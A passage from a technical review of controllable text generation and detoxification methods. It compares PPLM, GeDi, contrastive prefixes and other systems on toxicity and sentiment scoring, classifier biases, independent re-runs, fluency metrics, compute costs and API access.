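Human annotators then rated 300 texts for each setting, with at least three ratings per text. Welbl and colleagues oversampled texts with high Perspective scores and corrected for this in the averages. The remedies also reduced toxicity in the average human ratings, and settings with lower automatic scores generally had lower human scores. But after strong detoxification, the annotators judged most of the texts that Perspective still scored above 0.75 to be not toxic.

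A detail of the scoring helps to explain this. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, point out that Jigsaw adjusts the scores to a dataset in which half the texts are toxic. Taken at face value, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 in such a dataset. If only 3% of a model's texts are toxic, the same evidence gives

$$9 \times \frac{0.03}{0.97} \approx 0.28$$

or a probability of about 22%. If detoxification reduces the share of toxic texts to 0.5%, the probability is about 4%. The better a method works, the larger the share of false alarms among the texts that remain above the threshold. At that point a lower score may only mean that the method avoids harmless words that the classifier dislikes.

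### Side effects on minority groups

Many of the false alarms involve words for identities. Welbl and colleagues found that 30.2% of the high-scoring texts from their most strictly filtered model contained the word "gay". In Jigsaw's own early tests, its classifier had rated the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. A model that learns to avoid high scores from such a classifier may stop writing about gay people, even favourably.

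Welbl and colleagues checked how well models trained on filtered data could predict text about different groups. The strictest filter kept only 22% of the training documents and made prediction worse for every group, but not equally. The original model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, while the model trained on the filtered data did worse on sentences about women. Among the ethnic groups tested, prediction worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans, which had been the easiest to predict. Prediction also worsened more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in White-aligned English, which the original model already predicted better. Welbl and colleagues note that Xu and colleagues also found in 2021 that detoxification can amplify social biases and harms African-American English more.

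The experiments of Welbl and colleagues on group differences tested filtered training data, so they are indirect evidence about PPLM, GeDi or prefixes. The risk carries over because those methods learn from similar labels, but prediction loss might not reveal it. Welbl and colleagues prove that an output filter that accepts at least a share $\epsilon$ of texts can't raise the loss per token by more than

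$$-\frac{\ln \epsilon}{n}$$

for a text of $n$ tokens. A filter that rejects three quarters of all texts would raise the loss on a 100-token text by at most 0.014, even if it rejected every text about women. A small change in loss therefore doesn't show that a method is fair.

Automatic scores can also exaggerate a difference between groups. When the prompts were tweets, the filtered model had a toxicity probability of 22% for African-American English and 14% for White-aligned English. Human ratings of 100 texts per group showed no clear difference, with average toxicity of 0.02 and 0.04.

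### A judge that changes and then disappears

Jigsaw retrains Perspective from time to time, often without announcing it. In February 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts, whose published scores date from 2020. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (they report 49%), and the number of sentences in the top quarter of the scale fell from 25,000 to 5,228.

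Many of the changes corrected obvious errors; for example, the score for the opening "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02. The new version also reclassified 232 prompts as toxic, and those with the largest increases mostly contained obscenities that the older version had missed. The new scores are probably more accurate, but they are not comparable with the old ones, and which prompts count as "non-toxic" depends on when they were scored.

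The changes also affected rankings. HELM, a public benchmark of language models, had scored 37 models for toxicity over less than six months. Rescoring the same texts changed the results of 13 models and moved one OpenAI model from 35th place to 23rd.

Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the outputs from the DExperts paper. GPT-2, PPLM, GeDi and DExperts kept their relative positions, so the comparison among those four still holds. However, a later paper had compared its own method, UDDIA, with the old published scores. Rescoring the same text lowered UDDIA's expected maximum toxicity from 33.2% to 23.6%, although the paper was only a few months old. With every method scored by the same version, UDDIA compared less favourably with the others than its paper had reported.

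They advised publishing all generated texts and rescoring old ones before every comparison. Rescoring will soon be impossible because the service will shut down on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw offers no help with migration and mentions "various tools" as alternatives without naming any.

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, 61 of which use it to evaluate language models. They have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, and they list ten requirements for a replacement that researchers would control. They believe the main obstacle is that the field gives too little credit for building such tools, not that the technology is lacking. Researchers will be able to use the saved scores to test a new classifier against Perspective, but not to get Perspective scores for newly generated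 text. To compare a new detoxification method with PPLM, GeDi or DExperts, they will have to score the older methods' outputs with a different toxicity measure, generating new outputs where nobody kept the originals.

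## Independent re-runs of the published systems

Nearly all the comparisons so far come from researchers who were also presenting their own method. In a 2026 study, Lorandi and Belz of Dublin City University, who had no system of their own in the comparison, ran 12 published systems on the same prompts and scored all the output with the same classifiers.

Lorandi and Belz searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing, in September 2023. Of 380 candidate papers, 110 presented a new control method, and 44 of those dealt with sentiment, topic or required keywords. Only ten came with both code and trained models. They dropped two because their topics did not match the rest, then added two instruction-following models, LLaMA-2 70B Chat and Falcon 40B Instruct, and two common baselines from outside the archive, apparently PPLM and CTRL. Contrastive prefixes are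 missing, probably because Qian and colleagues had not published their code.

The prompts were 5,000 neutral openings from web pages, 1,571 story openings, 625 captions and the 35 prompts from the PPLM experiments. Each system wrote one text per prompt and target with each of three random seeds, so a typical sentiment score is based on about 43,000 texts and random variation has little effect on it. The averages weight each set by its size, so the web openings make up 69% of a score and the PPLM prompts, which most earlier comparisons relied on, make up 0.5%.

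The plan was to run every system with its original base model and settings. This avoids retuning, which Krause and colleagues had to do when they moved PPLM to GPT-2 XL, but it gives GeDi a base model more than four times the size of PPLM's. The maximum text length also varied, from 20 tokens for DExperts to 256 for CTRL.

### Sentiment scores and the choice of classifier

Prior CTG had the highest average. *Controllable Text Generation via Probability Density Estimation in the Latent Space* (2022) introduced this method, which builds on prefix-tuning. Contrastive training produces one prefix per attribute, but Prior CTG can use a region of them. An encoder turns each training sentence into a point, and a small network turns the point into a prefix that makes a frozen GPT-2 reproduce the sentence. The points for positive sentences form an irregular cloud, which a reversible transformation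 called a normalizing flow maps onto a bell-shaped distribution. To write a positive text, the program draws a point from that distribution, maps it back and uses the resulting prefix. It can also strengthen control by moving the point further from the negative region.

DisCup, in second place, also puts learned vectors before the prompt. It uses a classifier during training to identify text with the attribute, so it doesn't need one to generate text. BOLT and CAT-PAW, also in the table, change next-word probabilities. BOLT learns a set of adjustments for each text, and CAT-PAW is the position-aware method of Gu and colleagues.

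| System | Base model (parameters) | DistilBERT | T5 | DeBERTa | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 345 million | 92.8% | 92.8% | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| DisCup | 774 million | 92.9% | 92.5% | 89.1% | 91.5% |
| GeDi | 1.5 billion | 95.0% | 97.6% | 81.0% | 91.2% |
| LLaMA-2, no examples | 70 billion | 90.6% | 92.3% | 89.3% | 90.7% |
| Falcon, no examples | 40 billion | 79.8% | 79.7% | 79.9% | 79.8% |
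| PPLM | 345 million | 74.8% | 73.3% | 73.3% | 73.8% |
| BOLT | 774 million | 65.0% | 62.6% | 63.2% | 63.6% |
| CAT-PAW | 345 million | 61.2% | 60.8% | 61.2% | 61.1% |
| DExperts | 774 million | 50.5% | 50.3% | 50.4% | 50.4% |

The three classifiers agree closely on most systems but not on GeDi, which scores 97.6% with T5 and 81.0% with DeBERTa. This may be because DeBERTa tends to mistake positive text for negative. In a test on Yelp reviews, 98% of the reviews it labelled positive were positive, but it found only 73% of the positive reviews. GeDi was almost perfect on negative targets. If it scored 100% there with DeBERTa, its 81.0% average implies 62% on positive targets, whereas the same calculation for T5 gives 95%. GeDi's apparent weakness on positive sentiment may therefore come mostly from DeBERTa's errors.

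Which system wins also depends on the classifier. DeBERTa, which came from the Prior CTG team, is the only one of the three that ranks Prior CTG first. When Lorandi and Belz labelled each text by majority vote of the classifiers, GeDi won with 97.4%, ahead of DisCup (92.9%) and Prior CTG (92.4%). They preferred to average the classifiers' scores because DeBERTa agrees least with the other two and would usually be outvoted. DeBERTa is also the least accurate, so outvoting it may be an advantage, but DistilBERT and T5 were trained on the same Stanford film reviews and may share mistakes. GeDi's lead over PPLM is more reliable because it holds with every classifier, by 8 to 24 points.

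PPLM's score is harder to interpret. Lorandi and Belz generated one sample per prompt, so they could not use PPLM's ranking step. They also put the attribute word in front of the prompt, as in "positive:The potato", and deleted it from the output. That word may account for some of the steering. In the test by Qian and colleagues, plain GPT-2 reached 73.0% with a guiding sentence, almost the same as PPLM's 73.8% in Lorandi and Belz's re-run.

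The appendix also lists three gradient updates per token for PPLM on sentiment and ten on topic, although PPLM's inventors used ten for sentiment. The two numbers appear to be swapped, since the sentiment runs took about three times as long as the topic runs.

LLaMA-2 came within two points of the best system when given only an instruction. Adding two worked examples lowered its score from 90.7% to 82.1%. Lorandi and Belz conclude that examples do not help with this task, but neither of their examples expresses any sentiment, so a model that imitated them would write neutral text. The positive example was a factual sentence about tectonic activity on the Moon, and the negative one described the size of a test article for a spacecraft's sail.

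### Topics, and topics combined with sentiment

The topic test used the four categories of the AG News collection: world, sports, business, and science and technology. Several systems could write about only some of these topics, so the systems' averages cover different sets of topics.

| System | Topics tested | Average relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | all four | 84.3% |
| GeDi | all four | 84.0% |
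| PPLM | science and technology | 72.1% |
| CAT-PAW | science and technology | 62.0% |
| LLaMA-2, no examples | all four | 55.6% |
| Falcon, no examples | all four | 45.9% |
| CTRL | all except world | 40.6% |

PPLM's word lists for science, computers and space correspond to only one of the four categories, which was also the easiest for every system. In GeDi's topic experiment, a classifier trained on AG News assigned 68% of unsteered GPT-2 XL text to science. That experiment used different prompts, but it shows that a score of 72.1% on this category need not reflect much steering. PPLM again had the attribute word in front of its prompt. The 12-point gap between GeDi and PPLM is therefore weak evidence of which system controls topics better.

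GeDi and Prior CTG had a different advantage because both were trained on topics from AG News, as were all three classifiers. CTRL had no codes for sports or business, so it used its codes for fitness and for finance and law instead.

Lorandi and Belz also asked for sentiment and topic together and counted a text as successful only if it had both. Earlier papers usually averaged the two separate scores, which makes control look better than it is. Prior CTG had the right sentiment in 85.5% of texts and the right topic in 64.9%, an average of 75.2%, but only 53.9% had both. This is close to the 55.5% expected if the two were independent.

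They call PPLM the best system on this test in their discussion, but it is second in their table, with 51.9%. The comparison is also uneven, because PPLM again had only one topic to write about.

### A different measure of fluency

To measure fluency, Lorandi and Belz used the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR. Kann, Rothe and Filippova (2018), in *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation*, proposed it for judging generated text. For a sentence $S$ of $|S|$ tokens,

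$$\mathrm{SLOR}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\left(\ln p_M(S) - \sum_{t \in S} \ln p(t)\right)$$

where $p_M(S)$ is the probability that a language model gives to the sentence and $p(t)$ is the probability of token $t$ without any context. Higher is better. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) points out that this equals the average statistical association between each word and the words before it.

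SLOR's correction for word frequency stops rare words from lowering a sentence's fluency score. Kann and colleagues give the sentences "He is a citizen of France" and "He is a citizen of Tuvalu", which are equally fluent. Suppose a model gives "France" a probability of 1% here and "Tuvalu" 0.01%, while their overall frequencies are 0.01% and 0.0001%. The second sentence gets a worse perplexity because "Tuvalu" is a hundred times less likely. But the context makes each name a hundred times more likely than usual, so both contribute the same amount to SLOR.

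Kann and colleagues tested SLOR on 2,955 outputs from systems that shorten text. Its correlation with human fluency ratings was 0.454, compared with 0.325 for perplexity and 0.403 for the average log-probability per word, which is perplexity on a logarithmic scale. More than half of the improvement over perplexity therefore came from the change of scale, and the rest came from the correction for rare words.

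In the 2026 study, the two measures order the sentiment systems differently:

| System | Perplexity (lower is better) | SLOR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| BOLT | 17.0 | 13.2 |
| PPLM | 29.9 | 12.9 |
| LLaMA-2, no examples | 46.8 | 12.9 |
| Falcon, no examples | 1,910.9 | 12.7 |
| Prior CTG | 74.6 | 12.0 |
| DExperts | 64.9 | 11.9 |
| GeDi | 98.9 | 11.5 |
| DisCup | 117.5 | 11.4 |
| CAT-PAW | 128.8 | 10.7 |

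Nearly all the disagreement between perplexity and SLOR concerns LLaMA-2 and Falcon, the two instruction-following models. The correlation between the measures is −0.07 across all systems and −0.98 without those two. The latter is almost perfect agreement, because lower perplexity and higher SLOR both indicate more fluent text. The choice of measure therefore makes little difference when comparing PPLM with GeDi.

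A few extreme texts are a more likely cause of Falcon's perplexity of 1,911 than rare words. Lorandi and Belz suggest that Falcon and LLaMA-2 write good text with less common words, but to reach nearly the same SLOR as PPLM at that perplexity, Falcon's words would have to be implausibly rare, about 50 times rarer on average than PPLM's. If 99 texts have a perplexity of 30 and one has 100,000, the average is about 1,030. On the logarithmic scale that SLOR uses, the same extreme text raises the average only from 3.40 to 3.48.

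The SLOR values are also suspiciously high. If GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens were all equally common, a text that the model predicted with certainty would score 10.8. Ordinary text should score far lower because it consists mostly of common words. BLOOM, the second scoring model, has about 250,000 tokens, which raises the limit only to 12.4. Lorandi and Belz took $p(t)$ from the language models themselves instead of counting words in a corpus. Without context, a model probably estimates how often a token opens a text, which most tokens rarely do. The scores can still rank systems, but they are not quite the measure that Kann and colleagues validated.

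SLOR doesn't penalise repetition any more than perplexity does. In the topic test, CTRL had the best perplexity (17.9) and the best SLOR (15.0), but only 8.5% of its three-word sequences were distinct, compared with 89.1% for GeDi. CTRL's longer texts account for some of that difference. No human raters judged the output, so there is no independent check on fluency.

The appendix also shows that GeDi's program fills unused space with exclamation marks, so the strings of these marks in earlier GeDi samples were probably filler. Because Lorandi and Belz cut each GeDi text at its end marker, filler cannot explain GeDi's perplexity of 98.9.

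### Two systems that probably ran without steering

DExperts scored 50.4%, which Lorandi and Belz treat as a large discrepancy with the 95.4% in the original paper. But any unsteered model averages 50% over two targets, just as plain GPT-2 averaged 25% over four topics in the 2022 test.

The reason appears in the appendix, which lists the control strength $\alpha$ as 0.0. At zero the expert and anti-expert have no effect, whereas Liu and colleagues used 3.2. Unless the appendix contains a misprint, the 2026 study measured plain GPT-2 large, and its result can serve as the unsteered baseline that the study otherwise lacks.

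Multi CTG, an earlier method from the Prior CTG team, shows the same pattern. It produced the right sentiment in 50.1% of texts, the right topic in 24.9% and both in 12.5%, which are about the chance levels for two sentiments, four topics and eight combinations. The same researchers had already run this system successfully in *Reproducing the Metric-Based Evaluation of a Set of Controllable Text Generation Techniques* (Lorandi and Belz, 2024), where they measured 84.9% for sentiment and 84.5% for topic. In the 2026 run, either the steering was not applied or the program matched the texts with the wrong targets.

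### Original scores against new ones

For six systems, Lorandi and Belz could compare their results with published scores on the same prompts.

| System | Attribute | Original paper | 2026 re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | sentiment | 99.7% | 91.6% |
| Prior CTG | topic | 97.8% | 89.7% |
| DisCup | sentiment | 94.3% | 92.2% |
| BOLT | sentiment | 80.1% | 64.9% |
| DExperts | sentiment | 95.4% | 50.5% |
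| PPLM | sentiment | 78.8% | 82.2% |
| CAT-PAW | sentiment | 52.1% | 65.2% |
| CAT-PAW | topic | 49.1% | 76.5% |

Five of the eight scores fell in the re-runs. The correlation between old and new scores is 0.31, which is not statistically significant. The researchers conclude from this that published claims may substantially misrepresent what the systems can do.

The table supports that conclusion less strongly than it seems to. Removing only DExperts raises the correlation to 0.74, which is just short of significance with seven pairs. The drops for Prior CTG are also doubtful evidence against its inventors. In their 2024 reproduction, Lorandi and Belz ran the same version of Prior CTG on the same prompts, using the original team's code and classifiers. They got 99.3% for sentiment and 98.2% for topic, both within half a point of the published scores, and confirmed all 31 pairwise system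 rankings they checked.

The scoring rule explains part of the difference between the two re-runs on topic. The original team counted a text as correct if it passed the test for its target topic, whereas the 2026 study required the target to score higher than the other three topics. The cause of the difference on sentiment is unclear. The choice of classifier does not seem to explain it, because DeBERTa, which the original team used, gave Prior CTG 92.3% across all the prompts, no more than the other two classifiers did. The settings may have differed, since the appendix names a configuration file that seems to be meant for combining attributes.

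BOLT's 15-point fall is the only large one without an obvious explanation. GeDi is not in this comparison because its original sentiment test used prompts from books.

### Contrastive prefixes in other re-runs

Researchers who present a new method often re-run older ones for comparison. These re-runs are less neutral, but they include contrastive prefixes. Ma and colleagues ran several systems on GPT-2 medium with the 15 PPLM sentiment prompts, as baselines for their focused prefixes. The Prior CTG team did the same for its method. Kim and Do's *Don't Let It Fade* (2025) compared older systems with a diffusion language model, which repeatedly revises a whole text instead of writing it word by word.

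The table gives sentiment relevance, with perplexity in brackets. The perplexities in the first row cover other attributes as well.

| Re-run | PPLM | GeDi | Contrastive prefixes | DExperts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG paper | 80.0% (63.2) | 82.3% (81.6) | 89.5% (37.7) | not run |
| Ma and colleagues | not run | 97.3% (127.1) | 78.7% (23.1) | 82.0% (41.6) |
| Kim and Do | 42.6% (201.1) | 79.9% (98.6) | not run | 83.2% (31.8) |
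| Lorandi and Belz | 73.8% (29.9) | 91.2% (98.9) | not run | 50.4% (64.9), apparently unsteered |

Ma and colleagues found that GeDi had much higher relevance than contrastive prefixes but more than five times their perplexity, the same pattern as in the 2022 test. The results for topics were similar: GeDi reached 95.5% relevance with a perplexity of 93.9, and contrastive prefixes reached 85.8% with a perplexity of 38.2.

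In the Prior CTG paper, contrastive prefixes beat GeDi on sentiment. A second GeDi run, labelled "raw", reached 88.4% at a perplexity of 134.1, still just behind them. The classifier probably explains much of the reversal, because it was the same DeBERTa model that misses many positive texts. GeDi beat contrastive prefixes on negative targets, 93.9% to 88.4%, but lost on positive ones, 70.7% to 90.6%. PPLM's scores differed even more, at 97.2% on negative targets and 62.7% on positive ones. Prefixes may be less affected because their positive texts read more like the reviews DeBERTa was trained on.

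PPLM's 42.6% in the re-run by Kim and Do is below the 50% that an unsteered model would get from a two-way classifier. Either their classifier also had a "neutral" class or PPLM was not working properly. Kim and Do's detoxification results, by contrast, agree closely with the 2022 test. On 203 prompts chosen in the same way, they measured average toxicity of 30.6% for PPLM and 22.0% for GeDi, compared with the 30.0% and 20.5% that Qian and colleagues reported.

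## What each method costs in parameters, data, time and access

The three methods differ even more in the resources they need than in the text they produce. PPLM needs almost no training but a great deal of computation for every token. The reverse is true of contrastive prefixes, and GeDi needs a moderate amount of both.

### Parameters and memory

PPLM's classifier is a single layer with $e \times a + a$ parameters, where $e$ is the length of the output vectors and $a$ is the number of classes. A ten-position prefix on GPT-2 medium takes 10 × 24 × 2 × 1,024 = 491,520 numbers.

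| Addition to GPT-2 medium | Calculation | Numbers stored | Share of the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM, word list | none | 0 | 0% |
| PPLM, two-class classifier | 1,024 × 2 + 2 | 2,050 | 0.0006% |
| Two prefixes (sentiment) | 2 × 491,520 | 983,040 | 0.28% |
| Fourteen prefixes (DBpedia topics) | 14 × 491,520 | 6,881,280 | 2.0% |
| GeDi | a second GPT-2 medium | 345 million | 100% |

GeDi's guide model is 23% of the size of GPT-2 XL but only 0.2% of the size of GPT-3. A single guide can also steer towards either sentiment, or towards any of several topics.

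Lorandi and Belz re-ran published systems and list 1.5 GB of memory for PPLM, 9.4 GB for GeDi and 137.9 GB for LLaMA-2 70B. Most of the gap between PPLM and GeDi comes from GeDi's larger base model, GPT-2 XL (6.4 GB). GeDi's total also includes two 1.5 GB guides, one for sentiment and one for topics, although a run needs only one. With one guide and GPT-2 medium as the base model, GeDi would take about 3 GB.

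These totals are sums of model sizes and leave out working memory. This makes PPLM compare too favourably, because it has to keep the activations of each forward pass until the backward pass has used them. The GPT-2 figures also come to about four bytes per parameter and the LLaMA-2 figure to two, so storing GPT-2 at two bytes per parameter would halve its memory.

### Training

| Method | Labelled data for sentiment | Backward passes through the base model |
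|---|---|---|
| PPLM, word list | none (topics only) | for every generated token |
| PPLM, classifier | SST-5 film reviews | for every generated token |
| GeDi | 11,250 IMDb reviews | never |
| Contrastive prefixes | 11,250 IMDb reviews, or as few as 24 per class | during training only |

Training PPLM's classifier takes little compute because the base model only turns each text into vectors, and gradients are computed only for the single layer on top. GeDi's training updates every weight of the guide model but doesn't involve the base model. Krause and colleagues report that this training took less than a day on one GPU.

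Qian and colleagues don't give a training time for prefixes, but the computation can be estimated from their settings. They trained on the 11,250 reviews for 50 epochs, and the contrastive loss requires running each review under both prefixes. This takes about 1.1 million forward passes through GPT-2 medium and as many backward passes. The computation per text grows with the number of attributes, so each DBpedia text needs 14 passes in each direction to cover the dataset's 14 topics.

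PPLM's classifier and a contrastive prefix both need retraining if the base model changes, because the classifier was trained on the original model's output vectors and the prefix consists of keys and values for that model. A GeDi guide works with any base model that has the same vocabulary.

### Where the time goes

PPLM with a classifier makes ten updates per token. Each update takes a forward pass to get the steered probabilities, another to look one token ahead, and a backward pass through both. If a backward pass costs about as much as a forward one, that is four passes per update. Adding one pass for the original probabilities and one for the final ones gives

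$$1 + 10 \times (2 + 2) + 1 = 42$$

passes, where plain GPT-2 needs one. Krause and colleagues count only 20 extra passes because they leave out the look-ahead. The word-list version is much cheaper. It makes three updates and doesn't look ahead, so it needs 1 + 3 × 2 + 1 = 8 passes.

For each token, GeDi runs the base model once and the guide twice, with the two guide passes in parallel. A prefix needs no extra passes and only adds ten positions to the attention computation. Each of its 491,520 numbers is used in about one multiplication per token, and the model's own weights require roughly 345 million in total, so the prefix adds about 0.14% more work.

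### Three sets of timings

The table gives the published times in seconds, with the ratio to plain GPT-2 in brackets where there is one.

| System | Krause and colleagues, per token | Qian and colleagues, per completion | Lorandi and Belz, per sentiment text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 medium | XL for GeDi, medium for PPLM |
| Plain GPT-2 | 0.060 (1) | 0.507 (1) | – |
| Contrastive prefixes | – | 0.643 (1.3) | – |
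| GeDi | 0.095 (1.6) | 0.960 (1.9) | 2.84 |
| PPLM | 3.116 (52) | 11.212 (22) | 37.42 |
| PPLM's time divided by GeDi's | 33 | 12 | 13 |

GeDi's two time ratios are close to what we would expect from counting layers. A GPU works through a network's layers one after another, so for small models the number of layers affects the time more than the number of parameters does. The guide has 24 layers, so it should raise the time to 1.5 times the original with GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and to twice the original with GPT-2 medium, which has 24. The measured ratios are 1.6 and 1.9.

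The prefix's 27% slowdown is far more than the 0.14% expected from the arithmetic. Qian and colleagues don't explain the gap. Differences in the code or in the length of the completions are more likely causes than the prefix itself.

PPLM's slowdown varies most, from 22-fold to 52-fold, probably in part because the generated texts differed in length. With a classifier, PPLM changes the keys and values of every earlier token, so each update gets larger as the text grows. Krause and colleagues generated 256 tokens with GPT-2 XL, whose cache then holds about 39 million numbers. Qian and colleagues generated at most 50 tokens with GPT-2 medium, whose cache then holds about 2.5 million. Fixed overhead, such as choosing a token and handling the text, also takes up a larger share of the time with a small model, which lowers the ratio.

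Lorandi and Belz's figures don't give a comparable ratio because GeDi's base model was four times as large as PPLM's and its limit was 100 tokens, while PPLM's was 50, at least for topics. On equal terms, PPLM would probably be more than 13 times slower than GeDi. On topics, where PPLM used word lists, its time fell to 11.7 seconds and GeDi's was 3.2, a ratio of only 3.7.

In the same study, LLaMA-2 70B with a plain instruction took 1.9 seconds per text, less than GeDi. But LLaMA-2 ran on an A100 GPU, while GeDi ran on a slower A6000. The LLaMA-2 set-up is also unclear, because the appendix mentions a single A100 with 80 GB of memory, which could not hold the 137.9 GB model.

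Ranking adds to the computation PPLM needs, and none of the three timings seems to include it. Keeping one sentiment passage in ten means generating ten for each one published, which takes ten times the computation, although a GPU can process the ten together. Dathathri and colleagues used a five-token window and early stopping to keep topical text fluent, and both also save time.

### Access to the base model

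PPLM needs the most access because it reads the model's activations, computes gradients through its layers and writes to its cache. A prefix needs gradients during training, but afterwards it needs only a way to load its keys and values into the cache. GeDi needs only next-token probabilities and a guide model with the same vocabulary, so it can steer a model that the user can't download.

Krause and colleagues demonstrated this on GPT-3, which OpenAI offered only through an online interface (an API). The interface returned the log-probabilities of up to 100 likely next tokens. They repeated four steps:

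1. Send the text so far to GPT-3 and get the top 100 tokens.
2. Set the probability of every other token to zero and rescale the 100 to sum to one.
3. Reweight them with the 345-million-parameter guide and choose one.
4. Add the chosen token to the text and send the longer text back.

The guide can't promote a word outside the top 100, so Krause and colleagues steered GPT-3 more strongly, with an exponent of 90 instead of the 30 they used to detoxify GPT-2. Steering this way also needs one request per token. Continuing a 20-token prompt by 100 tokens takes 100 requests with a total of 6,950 input tokens, whereas an ordinary request would send 20. PPLM could not run on GPT-3 at all, and Krause and colleagues say it would have been too slow even with full access.

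Commercial interfaces later became more restrictive. *Sketch-Guided Constrained Decoding for Boosting Blackbox Large Language Models without Logit Access* (2024) reports that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-2 returned the probabilities of only the top five tokens and accepted a *logit bias*, a number that the user adds to a chosen token's score. Claude 2.1 and Claude Instant offered neither.

Security was one reason for the restrictions. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) used biases and log-probabilities together to extract information about a model's internals. After being told about this, OpenAI stopped biases from affecting the log-probabilities it reported. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) described OpenAI's interface as offering biases and the log-probability of the most likely token.

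That is still enough to work out any token's probability. The user searches for the smallest bias $\beta$ that makes the model choose the token. The token's log-probability is then the top token's log-probability minus $\beta$. Each request halves the search range, so if the range is 20 wide, eight requests find $\beta$ to within 0.1. Doing this for 100 candidates would take 800 requests per generated token.

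In logarithms, GeDi's weighting adds $\omega \log p_\theta(c \mid x_{\le t})$ to each candidate token's score, just as a logit bias would. A program could therefore compute this term with the guide and send it as a logit bias with each one-token request, without access to the base model's probabilities. It would have to omit GeDi's filter, which needs those probabilities, and the interface would have to accept biases for enough tokens. Krause and colleagues did not test this.

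Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, show that even when an interface accepts biases but hides all probabilities, rounding in the addition of a bias can reveal information about the hidden scores. They tested the attack on vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp, three programs for running open-weight models. Such findings give vendors a further reason to restrict biases, so anyone planning to use GeDi through a commercial interface should check the model's current documentation.

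All three methods are possible in principle with an open-weight model. But inference programs are built for fast forward passes, and PPLM also needs backward passes, so it would normally have to run in a slower training framework such as PyTorch.

### Estimates for a larger model

The following estimates assume a base model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and output vectors of 8,192 numbers. Its keys and values have 1,024 numbers each because, like many newer models, it shares them between attention heads. The GeDi guide is a model from the same family with one billion parameters and 16 layers.

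| Cost | GPT-2 medium | 70-billion-parameter model (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| PPLM's two-class classifier | 2,050 numbers | 16,386 numbers |
| One ten-position prefix | 491,520 numbers (0.14%) | 1.6 million numbers (0.002%) |
| GeDi's guide | 345 million parameters (100%) | 1 billion parameters (1.4%) |
| Time with PPLM | 22-fold | about 42-fold |
| Time with a prefix | 1.3-fold | almost unchanged |
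| Time with GeDi | 1.9-fold | 1.01- to 1.2-fold |

The lower figure for GeDi holds if time depends on the number of parameters, and the higher one if it depends on the number of layers. GeDi therefore adds proportionally less time as the base model grows. But the original guides use GPT-2's vocabulary, so a newer model family needs a newly trained guide.

PPLM still slows generation by a large factor, and the model is already much slower without it. If the plain model writes 30 tokens a second, a 300-token answer takes 10 seconds, but with PPLM's 42 passes per token it takes seven minutes. Long prompts slow it further because every update with a classifier changes the whole cache, which at 4,000 tokens holds 655 million numbers, or 1.3 GB at two bytes each.

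Training a prefix takes more computation with the larger base model because it still runs forward and backward through the whole model. With the same data and number of passes, it would take about 200 times as much computation as for GPT-2 medium. If the average review has 300 tokens and a GPU performs 400 trillion operations a second, training would take about 66 GPU-hours, spread over several GPUs because the model doesn't fit on one. That is reasonable for an attribute that many users need, but a lot for one that somebody wants to try once.

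### Which method suits which situation

| Situation | Method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The interface returns only text | none of the three | each needs at least probabilities, biases or the cache |
| The interface returns probabilities | GeDi | works from outside, at one request per token |
| Open weights, one attribute in constant use | contrastive prefixes | one training run, then almost no extra time or memory |
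| Open weights, a few dozen labelled texts | contrastive prefixes | trained with 24 texts per class, at some cost in fluency |
| Several base models with one vocabulary | GeDi | the same guide works with all of them |
| Users want to adjust the strength for each text | GeDi | the exponent and filter can change without retraining |
| A new topic, no training data, only a few short texts | PPLM with a word list | needs no training, and slow generation matters less |

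## Steering methods against plain instructions to newer models

PPLM, GeDi and contrastive prefixes date from a time when users could not just ask most language models for a cheerful paragraph. Instruction tuning changed this by training models further on requests paired with suitable answers. In the 2022 test, a five-word guiding sentence controlled the sentiment of GPT-2's output about as well as PPLM's gradients did, even though GPT-2 had no such training. Plain instructions are a much stronger alternative to steering methods when the model has been trained to follow them.

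### Guided decoding against prompted 7-billion-parameter models

*Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era* (Ashok and Póczos, 2024) compared four guided-decoding methods with plain instructions, mainly on Mistral 7B. The methods were FUDGE, DExperts, Air-Decoding and NeuroLogic A\*esque. NeuroLogic A\*esque generates the most likely continuation after each candidate word and scores the result, so it uses a single continuation where the exact rule averages over all of them.

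The instructions were minimal, such as "Continue the text" followed by "Make the output nontoxic". A second version added two worked examples. Crowd workers rated 50 texts per system and task (20 for world news) on a scale from 1 to 10. Each text received three ratings. The first author also wrote continuations as a human baseline. The table shows how well the texts fitted each attribute. Figures with an asterisk come from the base version of Mistral, the others from the instruction-tuned version.

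| System | Non-toxic | Positive | World news | Sensational | Exciting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human writer | 7.92 | 8.04 | 7.84 | 7.24 | 7.44 |
| Instruction | 7.86 | 8.11 | 7.89 | 7.20 | 7.53 |
| Instruction and two examples | 7.72 | 7.69 | 7.72 | 7.04 | 7.55 |
| FUDGE | 7.35 | 7.49 | 7.14 | 7.18 | 6.97 |
| NeuroLogic | 7.48 | 7.53 | 7.21 | 6.93 | 7.03 |
| DExperts | 7.22\* | 7.39\* | 7.20 | 6.91 | 6.84 |
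| Air-Decoding | 6.57\* | 7.02\* | 6.97 | 6.49 | 6.72 |
| No control | 6.48\* | 7.26\* | 6.79 | 7.08 | 6.76 |

A plain instruction did about as well as the human writer on all five tasks. The differences in score look small because the whole usable range is narrow. On positive sentiment, uncontrolled text and the human writer differ by only 0.78 points. FUDGE on the base model scored 7.63, which closes about half of that gap, and the instruction closed all of it. The result was the same with Falcon 7B and MPT 7B for toxicity and sentiment.

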